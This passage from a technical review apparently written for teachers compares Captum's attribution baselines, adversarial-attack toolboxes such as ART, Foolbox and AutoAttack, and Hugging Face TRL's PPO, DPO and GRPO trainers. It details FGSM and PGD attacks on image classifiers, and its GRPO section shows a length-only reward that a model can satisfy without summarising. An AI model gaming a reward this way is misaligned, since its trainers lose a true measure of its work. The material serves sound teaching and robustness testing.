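The tutorial then averages the scores over the test passengers and reports that age (−0.454) and being male (−0.359) appear to be the strongest features. The figure for age comes from comparing everyone with a newborn. If the student compared the passengers with their own average instead, the younger ones would probably get positive scores for age and the older ones negative scores, and these would largely cancel. In a linear model they would cancel exactly, for every feature. So the ranking is partly a result of the default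 baseline.

To its credit, the tutorial warns that averages can hide a lot. It plots the individual scores for the number of siblings and spouses aboard and notes that most are zero, probably because the feature equals the baseline. But it doesn't try a second baseline, and its code requests the convergence delta without ever printing it.

### Research on choosing a baseline

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternatives to a solid colour, using the image classifier Inception V4. One was the valid image furthest from the original, which avoids the blindness problem but contains a lot of information about the original. They also tried a blurred copy of the original, which gives less weight to pixels that resemble their neighbours, and two kinds of random noise.

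A single noisy baseline image can match the input at a few pixels by chance, so expected gradients averages the scores over many baselines. These can be real images from the training data. The student then has to choose a set of baselines instead of one, much like choosing the background data in SHAP.

To compare these options, they took 1,000 images that the network had classified correctly, removed the highest-scoring pixels and measured how quickly the output for the correct class fell. Training images and uniform noise beat most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did as well as these two when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a test can favour a baseline that resembles its method of removing pixels. In another test, which covered a box around the centre of the high scores, all the baselines performed about equally and only slightly better than random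 scores.

The study didn't name a best baseline. Removing pixels also produces an image unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output might fall because the image looks strange rather than because the missing pixels mattered. Students can still learn from the study to choose a baseline that means something in the data and to check whether their conclusion holds with a different one.

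Captum includes GradientSHAP, which is based on expected gradients and accepts a set of baselines. The README example uses ten random baselines, all within a few thousandths of zero, so a student who copies it is still using practically a zero baseline. With the Titanic data, a sample of real passengers would be more informative as baselines.

For language models, the library's developers have since made the choice more visible. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, a copy of the release notes, has an example from version 0.7.0 in which the user explains a model's continuation of a sentence about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida. The user also supplies the replacement words (Sarah, Seattle, Washington, doctor and "Her"), so it is clear that the scores compare Dave with Sarah. However, the method replaces only some of the words at a time, so the model also has to continue sentences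 about Dave and "her" interests. Independent replacement in SHAP has the same problem of unrealistic inputs.

A better baseline also has limits, because the impossibility theorem that applies to SHAP covers integrated gradients as well.

### The comparison matrix

An older copy of Captum's README sends readers who want the pros and cons of the methods to Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*. It has 19 rows, most of them for a single method. Some of the main entries are:

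| Method | Works on | Inputs run through the model for each example | Needs a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency (the plain gradient) | Differentiable models | 1 | No |
| Guided backpropagation | Differentiable models with ReLUs | 1 | No |
| Integrated gradients | Differentiable models | 1 per step | Yes, one |
| GradientSHAP | Differentiable models | 1 per sample | Yes, several |
| Feature ablation | Any model | 1 per feature | Yes, usually zero |
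| Feature permutation | Any model | 1 per feature | No |
| Shapley value | Any model | n × n! for n features | Yes, usually zero |

The first column after the method's name gives its type. Gradient methods use the network's internals, while perturbation methods change the input and observe the output. DeepLIFT's type is listed as "Application", which must be a mistake. The next column lists the models that each method can handle, which can prevent mistakes. According to this column, for example, guided backpropagation makes sense only for networks with ReLUs, and GradCAM was designed for convolutional networks, the usual type for images.

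Three columns help with planning by listing each method's memory use, whether it needs gradients as well as outputs, and how many inputs it runs through the model. With the Titanic network's 12 features, the formula for exact Shapley values gives about 5.7 billion inputs per passenger, so a student can see why the library also offers a sampling version.

The baseline column is a less reliable guide. Feature permutation is marked "No", but according to a note, it uses shuffled values from the batch as baselines, so the scores still depend on which examples the student includes. Input × gradient is also marked "No", but in a linear model it gives each feature's coefficient times its value, which is the same as integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. A student who chooses it to avoid picking a baseline is effectively using zero.

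The last column briefly describes each calculation. No column covers faithfulness, meaning how accurately the scores reflect what the model does. A student who wants a method that takes little compute and needs no baseline will end up with the plain gradient or guided backpropagation, and guided backpropagation did badly in a well-known test of faithfulness.

### Testing whether an explanation depends on the model

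The test comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and ran each method again. If the picture hardly changes, it can't reveal much about what the network learned. Guided backpropagation produced similar pictures even after they randomised the network's upper layers, but the plain gradient and GradCAM passed.

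Sturmfels and colleagues accept that the test is useful but show that it can mislead. They added noise to images of handwritten digits and varied its intensity by digit, so that a network could identify the digit from noise across the whole image. Expected gradients then looked the same for a trained network with over 99% accuracy and a random network. The method failed the test even though it correctly described a network that used the entire image. They built this case on purpose, and researchers would normally use unmodified images. For ordinary photos, though, nobody knows what the explanation for an accurate network should look like.

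Integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline, so the outline of an object can appear in the attribution map even if the model's weights are random. Passing the weight-randomization test doesn't show that a method is sound, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless scores would also pass.

Students will find little of this debate in Captum's documentation. Kokhlikyan and colleagues cite Adebayo's paper for the point that visual explanations can be misleading, but the README lists the paper as the reference for NoiseTunnel, a tool that smooths attributions by averaging over noisy copies of the input. Students who see the title there could easily assume the paper is about smoothing.

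Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* ends with two metrics for estimating how trustworthy an explanation is. Infidelity is the average squared error when attribution scores are used to predict how random changes to the input will change the model's output. Sensitivity measures how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly.

Infidelity is more relevant than sensitivity because it compares the scores with the model's behaviour, though the result depends on which random changes to the input the student chooses. Sensitivity can't establish faithfulness, since a method that gave every input the same scores would be perfectly stable. The summaries on Captum's tutorials page mention neither metric, so a student who stays with the tutorials may never use them.

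### When methods disagree

Switching between methods is so easy that students will soon get conflicting answers. The README contains an example, although it doesn't discuss it. It applies several methods to a small network with three features, and for the second of its two inputs the scores are:

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0 | −0.22 | −5.20 |
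| DeepLIFT | 0 | −0.22 | −5.20 |
| GradientSHAP | −0.39 | −0.28 | −4.69 |

The first feature is irrelevant according to two of the methods but the second most important according to GradientSHAP. The network is small enough that a reader can work out why. The first feature affects the output by two routes, and the two effects cancel as long as the first feature is smaller than the third. GradientSHAP adds random noise to the input, and in one of the README's four samples the noise probably pushed the first feature above the third, so the effects no longer cancelled.

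DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity at the baseline. Here it uses the same zero baseline as integrated gradients, so the agreement between the two methods is weak evidence, and a majority vote among methods would be a poor way to settle the disagreement. It would help to run GradientSHAP with more than four samples, and to change the first feature directly and watch the output.

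*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) found that popular explanation methods frequently disagree and that data scientists tend to resolve the conflict with ad hoc heuristics. A beginner with Captum has even less to go on, because the comparison matrix would point them to the method that needs less computation.

### The PyTorch lesson and the state of the library

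Many students will meet Captum through the lesson in PyTorch's beginner series. The lesson uses integrated gradients, occlusion (which covers one patch of the image at a time) and GradCAM in turn to explain why the network ResNet-18 classifies a photo as a cat. The code for integrated gradients sets the number of steps to 200 but doesn't set a baseline, and the text beside it doesn't mention one.

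The default baseline of zero is a brownish grey here, not black, because the lesson first normalises the image by subtracting the average colour of ImageNet, the collection of photos on which the network was trained. The method therefore gives no attribution to pixels of that colour. To get a black baseline, the student would have to pass in values of about −2.1, −2.0 and −1.8 for red, green and blue.

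The lesson tells students to expect the strongest signal around the cat, but Sturmfels and colleagues give an example where a signal around the object would be misleading. They marked the corner of each digit image with a patch that revealed the answer, and a network learned to rely on it. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, produced an attractive outline of the digit. Expected gradients correctly highlighted the corner, but the result looked worse.

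The last part of the lesson uses Captum Insights, an interactive viewer. The code for this part includes a comment that the baseline is all zeros and may differ depending on the data, which is the closest the lesson comes to explaining the choice of baseline. The developers retired Captum Insights after version 0.8.0, but a copy of the lesson from June 2026 still included it. This part no longer works with the latest version of Captum, which the lesson recommends installing.

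Development of Captum continues slowly. The piwheels package listing *captum* dates version 0.8.0 to March 2025 and version 0.9.0 to April 2026. Recent additions include attribution for language models and methods that trace a prediction back to influential training examples. Version 0.9.0 needs Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3 or later, but Captum's *Getting Started* page still lists Python 3.6 and PyTorch 1.2.

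A teacher who assigns the PyTorch lesson could replace the part on Captum Insights with a short exercise. Students would rerun integrated gradients with a black baseline and explain why the attribution map for the cat image changed.

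## Adversarial robustness toolboxes

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer. In the best-known illustration, a network that recognises a photo of a panda labels it a gibbon after a change too small for people to notice. Researchers attack image classifiers this way to measure their robustness, meaning how well they keep answering correctly when someone tampers with the images.

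The perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), limits how much an attacker may change an image. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a panda with one of a gibbon. Most image attacks measure the change with the L-infinity norm, under which no pixel value may change by more than ε. For an image with colour values from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 lets each value rise or fall by at most 8.

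A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still classifies correctly under attack at a given budget. An attack can only give an upper limit on this figure, because a better attack might succeed on images where the first one failed.

### One step or many

When developers train a network, they compute the gradient of the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, and adjust the weights to reduce it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) leaves the weights alone and changes the image to increase the loss. Inkawhich (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation*, the official PyTorch tutorial, gives this formula for the altered image x′:

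```
x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇x J(θ, x, y) )
```

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, θ is the model's weights and J is the loss. The gradient has one value per pixel, and the sign function keeps only the sign of each value, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by exactly ε. The code then clips the result to the valid range of pixel values.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each one:

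```
x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign( ∇x J(θ, x(t), y) ) ]
```

The projection Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range. Many implementations start from a random point within ε of the original image. With a single step of size ε from the original image, PGD is the same as FGSM.

### The first attack in the documentation

The official PyTorch and TensorFlow tutorials on adversarial examples teach only the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The PyTorch tutorial, by Inkawhich, first explains what an attacker might know and want, then attacks 10,000 MNIST digits with perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.3. TensorFlow's *Adversarial example using FGSM* attacks one photo of a Labrador and recommends the CleverHans library for further attacks. An old set of CleverHans tutorials also directs beginners to FGSM on MNIST.

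The index of IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) lists attacks in roughly alphabetical order, starting with Adversarial Patch. This order doesn't help a beginner. The "Get Started" examples use FGSM on MNIST, and ART's developers note that they chose the parameters to reduce computation rather than to improve accuracy.

Foolbox is the exception. The first script in its *Examples* runs PGD on ResNet-18 at several perturbation budgets and then reports robust accuracy. A student who copies it starts with a stronger attack and sees how the result depends on the budget.

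FGSM is a good attack to start with because its formula takes one line of code and Inkawhich's whole script runs in about two and a half minutes. Replacing FGSM with 40 steps of PGD would probably take more than an hour, because the script processes one image at a time. Both official tutorials mention that researchers have since developed other attacks, but neither warns that high accuracy under FGSM is weak evidence of robustness.

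### Why the one-step attack isn't enough

FGSM assumes that the gradient at the original image is still a good guide after a move of size ε. Suppose an image has a single pixel, which changes by δ, and the model is wrong only when δ is between 0.1 and 0.2. The loss rises until δ reaches 0.15, then falls.

With a budget of 0.3, FGSM follows the gradient upwards in one step to 0.3, where the model is correct, so the attack fails. PGD with steps of 0.07 moves to 0.07 and then to 0.14, where the model is wrong. FGSM would also have succeeded with a smaller budget of 0.15. The example gives students a useful warning sign. If an attack gets less successful as the budget grows, the attack is at fault, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does.

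This happens with real networks too. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Madry and colleagues trained a large network on FGSM examples made from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photos. The network classified 90.3% of clean images correctly. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. It had learned to resist one attack, probably by using clues to the correct label in the perturbation itself.

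Researchers published many defences in those years that others soon broke. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on making gradients useless to an attacker, which doesn't remove the adversarial examples. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) then wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences. They point out that FGSM was never meant to be a strong attack for evaluating defences and should never be the only attack used.

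The guide also recommends several checks that a student can run. An iterated attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack, and an attack with a large enough budget should defeat any model. For instance, with pixels from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could do better than guessing. The guide predates the standard test suites that researchers now use, but these checks need only a few more lines of code.

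Adversarial robustness toolboxes would improve the University of Idaho assignment, which sets a target of 50% accuracy after retraining. If students used FGSM, a one-step attack, for both the retraining and the test, a network could pass easily even if it scored 0.0% under PGD, a stronger multi-step attack. A teacher could require 50% accuracy under PGD as well.

### Default settings

The toolboxes have very different defaults for PGD with the L-infinity norm. Torchattacks, a PyTorch library, and Captum, which has a small robustness module alongside its attribution methods, are useful for comparison.

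| Toolbox | Budget | Step size | Steps | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 0.3 | 0.1 | 100 | No |
| Foolbox | User must choose | 1/30 of the budget | 40 | Yes |
| Torchattacks | 8/255 | 2/255 | 10 | Yes |
| CleverHans, version 4 | User must choose | User must choose | User must choose | Yes |
| Captum | User must choose | User must choose | User must choose | No |

The default perturbation budget for FGSM is 0.3 in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and 8/255 in Torchattacks. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's starter script, *get started tensorflow*, sets the budget to 0.2, so a student who copies the script and later deletes that argument returns to the default of 0.3 and gets a stronger attack.

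Madry and colleagues attacked MNIST with a budget (epsilon) of 0.3 and 40 steps of size 0.01. Foolbox expresses the step size as a fraction of epsilon, so it scales when a student changes epsilon. In the other toolboxes the step size is a fixed number, so changing only epsilon can make the attack ineffective.

Suppose a student runs PGD from Torchattacks on MNIST and raises the budget, epsilon, to 0.3 but keeps the other defaults. The ten steps of 2/255 add up to 0.078, so each pixel can move only about a quarter of the budget from its starting point. The attack is much weaker than "PGD with epsilon 0.3" suggests. The Torchattacks page makes this easy to overlook, since its sample code for PGD uses a step of 1/255, half the default.

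In ART, a student who lowers the budget to 8/255 for colour photos also has to lower the step from 0.1. Otherwise the step is more than three times the budget. Every move would overshoot the limit and the projection would pull it back, so the attack couldn't search the space in between.

If the student supplies no labels, ART's attack defaults to the model's own predictions and perturbs the images to change them. The developers do this to avoid "label leaking", in which a perturbation made with the correct label reveals that label. But if the model misclassified the original image, the attack may change its prediction to the correct one, and the script then counts the image as a success for the model. This has little effect on MNIST, where nearly every initial prediction is correct, but it could noticeably raise the measured robustness of a model with 60% clean accuracy. Inkawhich avoids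 the problem by skipping images that the model already gets wrong and still counting them as errors.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox reference doesn't always make clear what epsilon is. For FGSM, it describes `eps` as the "attack step size". This is accurate for a one-step attack, but a student wouldn't learn from it that `eps` limits how much the attacker can change the input. The same page describes `eps` for another attack as the maximum perturbation, which is much clearer.

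Captum gives no defaults for the perturbation budget or step size, so students have to choose values, though they may just copy them from elsewhere. Foolbox's approach seems better for teaching because the student chooses the budget, which determines what the experiment tests, and the library supplies a reasonable step size.

### What a budget of 0.3 means

A bare 0.3 has no fixed meaning, because its size depends on the scale of the inputs. Image files usually store values from 0 to 255, and programmers rescale them before giving them to a network. Converting the budget to a scale from 0 to 1 makes different experiments comparable:

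| Inputs to the attack | What 0.3 means on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Pixels from 0 to 1 | 0.3 |
| Pixels from −1 to 1 | 0.15 |
| MNIST pixels divided by their standard deviation, 0.3081 | 0.092 |
| Pixels from 0 to 255 | 0.0012 |

When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.3 is 9.6 times the common CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 and lets each colour value move by up to 76 levels out of 255. That would badly damage most photos, but MNIST tolerates it because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Inkawhich notes that the changes become noticeable at about 0.15 and that people can still recognise the digits at 0.3.

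The third row matters for the PyTorch tutorial because its network expects normalised images. The code subtracts the average pixel value, 0.1307, from each pixel value p and divides the result by 0.3081 to get z. A change of 0.3 in z therefore changes p by only 0.3 × 0.3081, or about 0.092.

Inkawhich's code handles normalisation correctly. It computes the gradient on the normalised image, converts the image back to the scale from 0 to 1, applies FGSM, clips the result and normalises it again. Using the gradient from the normalised image is fine because FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, and dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign.

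The tutorial's results show how much skipping the conversion would distort the measured accuracy. Accuracy is 98.7% with no attack, 90.6% at a budget of 0.1 and 16.5% at 0.3. A student who added 0.3 to the normalised images, and adjusted the clipping to match, would really be using a budget of 0.092. They would measure an accuracy of about 91% instead of 16.5%, so the model would look much more robust than it is.

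The tutorial explains the conversion only in a short code comment about restoring the original scale. Its text also no longer matches the results. Inkawhich writes that accuracy falls to random guessing between budgets of 0.25 and 0.3, but the printed accuracy at 0.3 is 16.5%, and guessing among ten digits would give 10%. Two other figures in the text are off by a few points, probably because someone updated the code but left the description of an earlier run.

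TensorFlow's tutorial uses inputs from −1 to 1, so its perturbation budget (epsilon) of 0.1 would be 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The code converts the images to that scale before displaying them, but the tutorial includes no instruction to convert epsilon too. A student comparing the two tutorials could easily think they use the same budget.

ART's defaults do not all suit the same pixel scale. Its universal perturbation attack, which looks for one change that fools the model on many images, has a default L-infinity budget of 10. This is close to the CIFAR-10 budget if pixels range from 0 to 255, but it imposes no limit if they range from 0 to 1.

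Students can switch FGSM in ART to the L2 norm with one argument, but the default budget of 0.3 then allows a far smaller change. The L2 norm measures the overall size of the change by squaring the change to each pixel, adding up the squares and taking the square root. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so an L2 budget of 0.3 spread evenly over them would change each one by 0.3/28, or about 0.011.

MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.iterative_gradient_method* defines the perturbation budget as a proportion of the data range, which the user can specify. A value of 0.3 then means the same thing for pixels from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 255, although it is still too large for most colour photos. Students using other libraries can be equally clear by reporting the norm, the pixel range and the budget.

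### Differences between implementations

Two libraries may not run the same attack equally well, even with matching settings. For *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested more than 100 attack implementations in over 800 configurations, using models trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They included several libraries' versions of the same attacks and gave every attack the same limit on model queries.

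For each image, AttackBench took the smallest successful perturbation that any attack had found and measured how close each implementation came to it. Very few attacks did consistently well. Implementations of the same attack differed between libraries, and programming problems kept some from finding good solutions or from running at all. So a student's report that a model is "robust to PGD" is incomplete unless it also names the library, version and settings. The comparison can't show how close the best known perturbations are to the true minimum, because they also come from attacks, which may have missed smaller ones.

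Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) looked at how to tell whether a particular attack has failed. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, they propose six automatic checks and test them on more than 15 models in three application areas. The checks look for these signs:

- the model gives the attack no usable gradient
- the model's output changes when it sees the same image again
- the attack finds an adversarial example and then loses it
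- the attack stops while it is still making progress
- the attack fools a substitute model but not the target
- the attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation

The single-pixel example also shows the third problem. PGD reaches 0.14 after two steps and fools the model, but the third step moves it to 0.21, where the model is correct again. If the software returns only the last image, the student will count this as a failed attack. Pintor and colleagues found this flaw in the PGD code that CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks had at the time. Keeping any successful image found along the way fixes it.

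A beginner can make some of these checks without special software. Plotting the loss at each step shows whether the attack was still improving when it stopped, and running the attack in Foolbox with a very large epsilon shows whether it can succeed at all. These checks can't prove that a model is robust, but a failed check gives the student something specific to fix.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

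Because it is easy to get so many settings wrong, researchers now often use a fixed set of attacks. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and needs no gradients. The user chooses the norm and the budget, and an image counts as correctly classified only if the model withstands all four attacks.

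Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 published models. In all but one case, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original researchers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. Square Attack, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, is particularly useful because it can work even when a defence hides the model's gradients.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard from Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses AutoAttack to compare models at fixed perturbation budgets, such as 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Students can download many of the models to check their own attack code. If a model's robust accuracy under their PGD attack is much higher than the leaderboard lists at the same budget, their attack is probably too weak.

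Students need to run the full AutoAttack suite to make that comparison, because the separate versions of its attacks in other libraries have lower default limits. The self-adjusting version of PGD in Torchattacks runs for 10 steps by default, compared with 100 in AutoAttack. ART's separate Square Attack class stops after 100 iterations by default, compared with 5,000 queries in AutoAttack.

The most serious weakness of a fixed test is that developers can, deliberately or not, design a defence that defeats these particular four attacks. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defences by designing attacks for each one, even though most of the original researchers had already tried to do this themselves. RobustBench deals with part of the problem by listing a lower accuracy when someone finds a stronger attack. It also excludes models that behave randomly or block gradients,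 so it can't rank every kind of defence.

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Strassel and colleagues (2022) argue that AutoAttack's changes at 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because simple detectors and even people can spot them. They also found that results on small CIFAR-10 images don't carry over well to larger images. Their argument bears more on whether the benchmark represents real attackers than on whether one model withstands a given budget better than another.

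For most student projects, AutoAttack is a better final test than a single PGD run with default settings. But it makes a poor first lesson, because a student can get a reliable robustness estimate from it without learning what a gradient step is. A course could have students write FGSM and PGD themselves, then use AutoAttack to see how many adversarial examples their own attacks missed.

### Which toolboxes developers still maintain

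The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) has the clearest signs of continuing work. The Linux Foundation now hosts it, and it has mailing lists for users and developers. Trusted-AI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.19*, a copy of the code page, shows changes from January 2025, and version 1.20.1 followed.

Foolbox released version 3.3.4 in March 2024 and has been much less active than ART. Its older documentation can mislead students because the meaning of epsilon changed. In version 2.3, described in Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, PGD could use the student's epsilon as a starting value and search for a suitable one, whereas version 3 treats it as the limit. Torchattacks had its last major round of updates in 2023.

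CleverHans is the weakest choice for a new course. Version 4 dates from 2021, and the library's website still documents an older interface built on TensorFlow sessions, which TensorFlow 2 no longer uses by default. TensorFlow's tutorial was run in December 2025 but still recommends the library.

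## Hugging Face TRL: training from preferences and rewards

TRL (Transformers Reinforcement Learning) is hard to teach from because its developers add methods and change defaults so often that a student's results can depend on the month they installed it. CleverHans has the opposite problem, because its documentation has stopped changing. TRL's best-known methods for learning from feedback are PPO, DPO and GRPO.

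### PPO and the learned reward model

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017. To use it on a chatbot, developers first collect pairs of answers and ask people which answer in each pair is better. They then train a reward model, a separate network that gives an answer a score r, by minimising this loss:

```
−log σ( r(better answer) − r(worse answer) )
```

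The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so the loss is small when the better answer scores much higher.

Next, the language model writes answers to new prompts and the reward model scores them. PPO makes the answers that scored better than expected more likely. The expectation comes from a value model, which predicts the score. Overall, training tries to maximise:

```
average reward − β × KL( trained model ‖ reference model )
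```

The reference model is a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage. The KL divergence is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. Developers include the penalty because a reward model only approximates human judgement. It was trained on answers much like those of the reference model, so a language model that moves far from the reference model may produce odd answers that score highly but that people would dislike.

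While the KL penalty limits how far the model moves in total, PPO also uses clipping to limit how far it moves in each round. Clipping compares the model with the version that wrote the current batch of answers. With the usual limit of 0.2, once a token (a word or part of a word) in a good answer has become 20% more likely than it was under that version, making it even more likely does not improve the training objective further.

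### DPO

DPO needs no reward model and no newly written answers, because it trains the language model directly on the pairs. If y⁺ is the better answer and y⁻ the worse one, the loss is:

```
               ⎡      π(y⁺)           π(y⁻)   ⎤
−log σ ( β  ×  ⎢ log ───────  −  log ───────  ⎥ )
               ⎣     πref(y⁺)        πref(y⁻) ⎦
```

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, and πref is the probability under the reference model. Beta defaults to 0.1 in version 0.8.1 of the library, according to Hugging Face's *Trainer* page. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which pairs research papers with TRL settings, lists the same value for the original DPO paper.

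At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is log 2, or 0.693. To reduce the loss to 0.405, the model has to shift its relative preference for the better answer by a factor of 2 to the power 1/beta. That factor is 4 with a beta of 0.5 and 1,024 with a beta of 0.1. A low beta therefore lets training move the model much further from the reference, even though the formula has no separate KL term.

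The loss depends only on how the probability of the better answer changes relative to that of the worse one. It is the same whether the better answer becomes twice as likely and the worse one half as likely, or the better answer becomes half as likely and the worse one an eighth as likely. A student who watches only the loss would see equal progress in both cases, although in the second the model has become less likely to write the answer people preferred.

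The DPO quick start in TRL's README shows none of this. It passes the trainer a model and a dataset, and leaves beta and the reference model at their defaults.

### GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a variant of PPO from *DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 paper by Shao and colleagues. It uses less memory because it has no value model. Instead, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, eight by default, and GRPO compares them with each other. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* page, the advantage of answer i, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is:

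```
A(i) = ( r(i) − mean of the group's rewards ) / standard deviation of the group's rewards
```

Suppose correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. If two of the eight are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct answers have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. TRL logs how often this happens as `frac_reward_zero_std`.

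Dividing by the standard deviation also increases the weight of very hard and very easy questions relative to those in between. When one answer in eight is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division triples the advantages. When four are correct, it is 0.5, so the division doubles them. Hugging Face mentions this difficulty bias and explains how to turn off the scaling, which is on by default.

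### Which method comes first

TRL began as a PPO library. Its early package description, PyPI's *Welcome to Transformer Reinforcement Learning (trl)*, calls it an implementation of PPO for language models. Later copies of the documentation show how the order changed:

| Copy | Methods in the order of presentation | Place of PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Version 0.1.1 | PPO, for GPT-2, BLOOM and GPT-Neo | The only method |
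| Version 0.7.0 | Supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling, PPO | Last step of a pipeline |
| Version 0.8.1, trainer page | PPO, reward modelling, supervised fine-tuning, DPO | First |
| June 2026, front page | Supervised fine-tuning, GRPO, DPO, reward modelling | Lower down, as experimental |
| Version 1.11.0, README | Supervised fine-tuning, GRPO, DPO, KTO, reward modelling | No quick start |

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) learns from single answers that people marked as good or bad. The new order has spread beyond Hugging Face's own pages. *Transformers Reinforcement Learning*, a short page from the text generation engine vLLM, introduces TRL with the same four methods as the June front page.

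The dates of the articles linked from the front page fit this history. The oldest, from December 2022, explains reinforcement learning from human feedback. An article on training Llama 2 with DPO followed in August 2023, and one on reproducing DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, in January 2025.

Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), which announces the library's first major version, explains that the developers try to assume as little as possible about post-training because even its core keeps changing. PPO made a learned reward model look essential, but then DPO worked without one. GRPO brought back scoring, but for mathematics and code the score often comes from a program that checks the answer.

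The order affects which ideas students meet at all. Someone who followed version 0.7.0 trained a reward model before reaching PPO, which came with a KL penalty. In version 0.8.1, the penalty's weight started at 0.2 and was adjusted automatically during training. A student who follows today's README meets GRPO second, with a reward function ready to import and no KL penalty. They can train a model by reinforcement learning without asking where rewards come from when answers can't be checked automatically, as with most questions about helpfulness or harm.

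### What "experimental" means

By the announcement on 31 March 2026, TRL had more than 75 post-training methods and 3 million downloads a month. The download count may overstate the number of users, because automated systems may install the same package many times a day. But other popular tools, such as Unsloth and Axolotl, run on top of TRL, and Hugging Face writes that changing a default in TRL could immediately cause problems for their users.

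The developers therefore split the library into two tiers. The stable tier follows semantic versioning, so changes that break existing code wait for a new major version. It included supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reward modelling, GRPO and RLOO. Methods in the experimental tier can change or disappear in any release. The developers decide whether to promote a method to the stable tier by weighing how much work it takes to maintain against how many people use it. A rarely used method can still qualify if it takes little work to maintain. RLOO, for instance, is close to GRPO and shares much of its code almost line for line.

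PPO now has the experimental label, which means that code written for `PPOTrainer` may stop working after an update. A course that uses it should pin the library version. The label doesn't mean that PPO is new, unproven or worse than GRPO. PPO is the oldest reinforcement learning method in the library, and GRPO takes its clipping from it. The announcement gives no reason for the label, though PPO's need for a value model probably adds to the work of maintaining it.

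The label has little to do with the quality of a method. KTO, published in 2024, was labeled experimental on the June front page, and by version 1.11.0 users could import it from the main package, although the method itself hadn't changed. A stable method can also have unsuitable defaults, since "stable" only means that working code will keep working. The front page explains the label with a single word in a legend, and a student who reads "experimental" in its ordinary scientific sense will misunderstand it. A label such as "may change without notice" would be clearer.

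TRL's developers prefer repeated code to shared abstractions, which helps students because each trainer's file contains most of the code for its method. A student who wants to know how GRPO computes its loss can read one file instead of following calls through several.

### Two versions of the GRPO page

A copy of Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* page from April 2025 and the one from June 2026 describe the same trainer, but many details differ:

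| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the quick start | Closeness to 20 characters | Correct mathematics |
| `beta`, the weight of the KL penalty | 0.04 | 0.0 |
| `loss_type` | `"bnpo"` | `"dapo"` |
| `temperature`, the randomness of sampling | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| `top_k`, the number of likeliest tokens to sample from | 50 | No limit |
| `max_completion_length` | 256 tokens | 256 tokens |

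The older quick start trains a small Qwen model on prompts that ask for a summary of a text. Its reward function takes one line:

```
return [-abs(20 - len(completion)) for completion in completions]
```

An answer of 20 characters scores 0, the maximum, and one of 120 characters scores −100. The letter "a" typed 20 times would also score 0. This reward is useless for training a summariser but very good for teaching, because the student can see the whole reward function and predict that the model will learn to write something short, whether or not it summarises the text. Reinforcement learning improves whatever the reward measures, and in this example the measure is clearly different from the goal.

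The newer quick start trains on DeepMath-103K, a set of mathematics problems, using the reward function `accuracy_reward`. This is much closer to how researchers use GRPO, and the student's model might get better at mathematics. But the student imports the reward function instead of reading it, so they don't see how it defines a correct answer.

The new example passes no settings, so the model must finish each solution within the default limit of 256 tokens, roughly 200 words. A longer solution is cut off before its final answer and will probably count as wrong, even if every step so far was right. The `mask_truncated_completions` setting leaves unfinished answers out of the loss so that training doesn't penalise them, but it is off by default. The recipes in the paper index allow from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. A student can check for this problem in the log, where `completions/clipped_ratio`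 is the share of answers that reached the limit before finishing.

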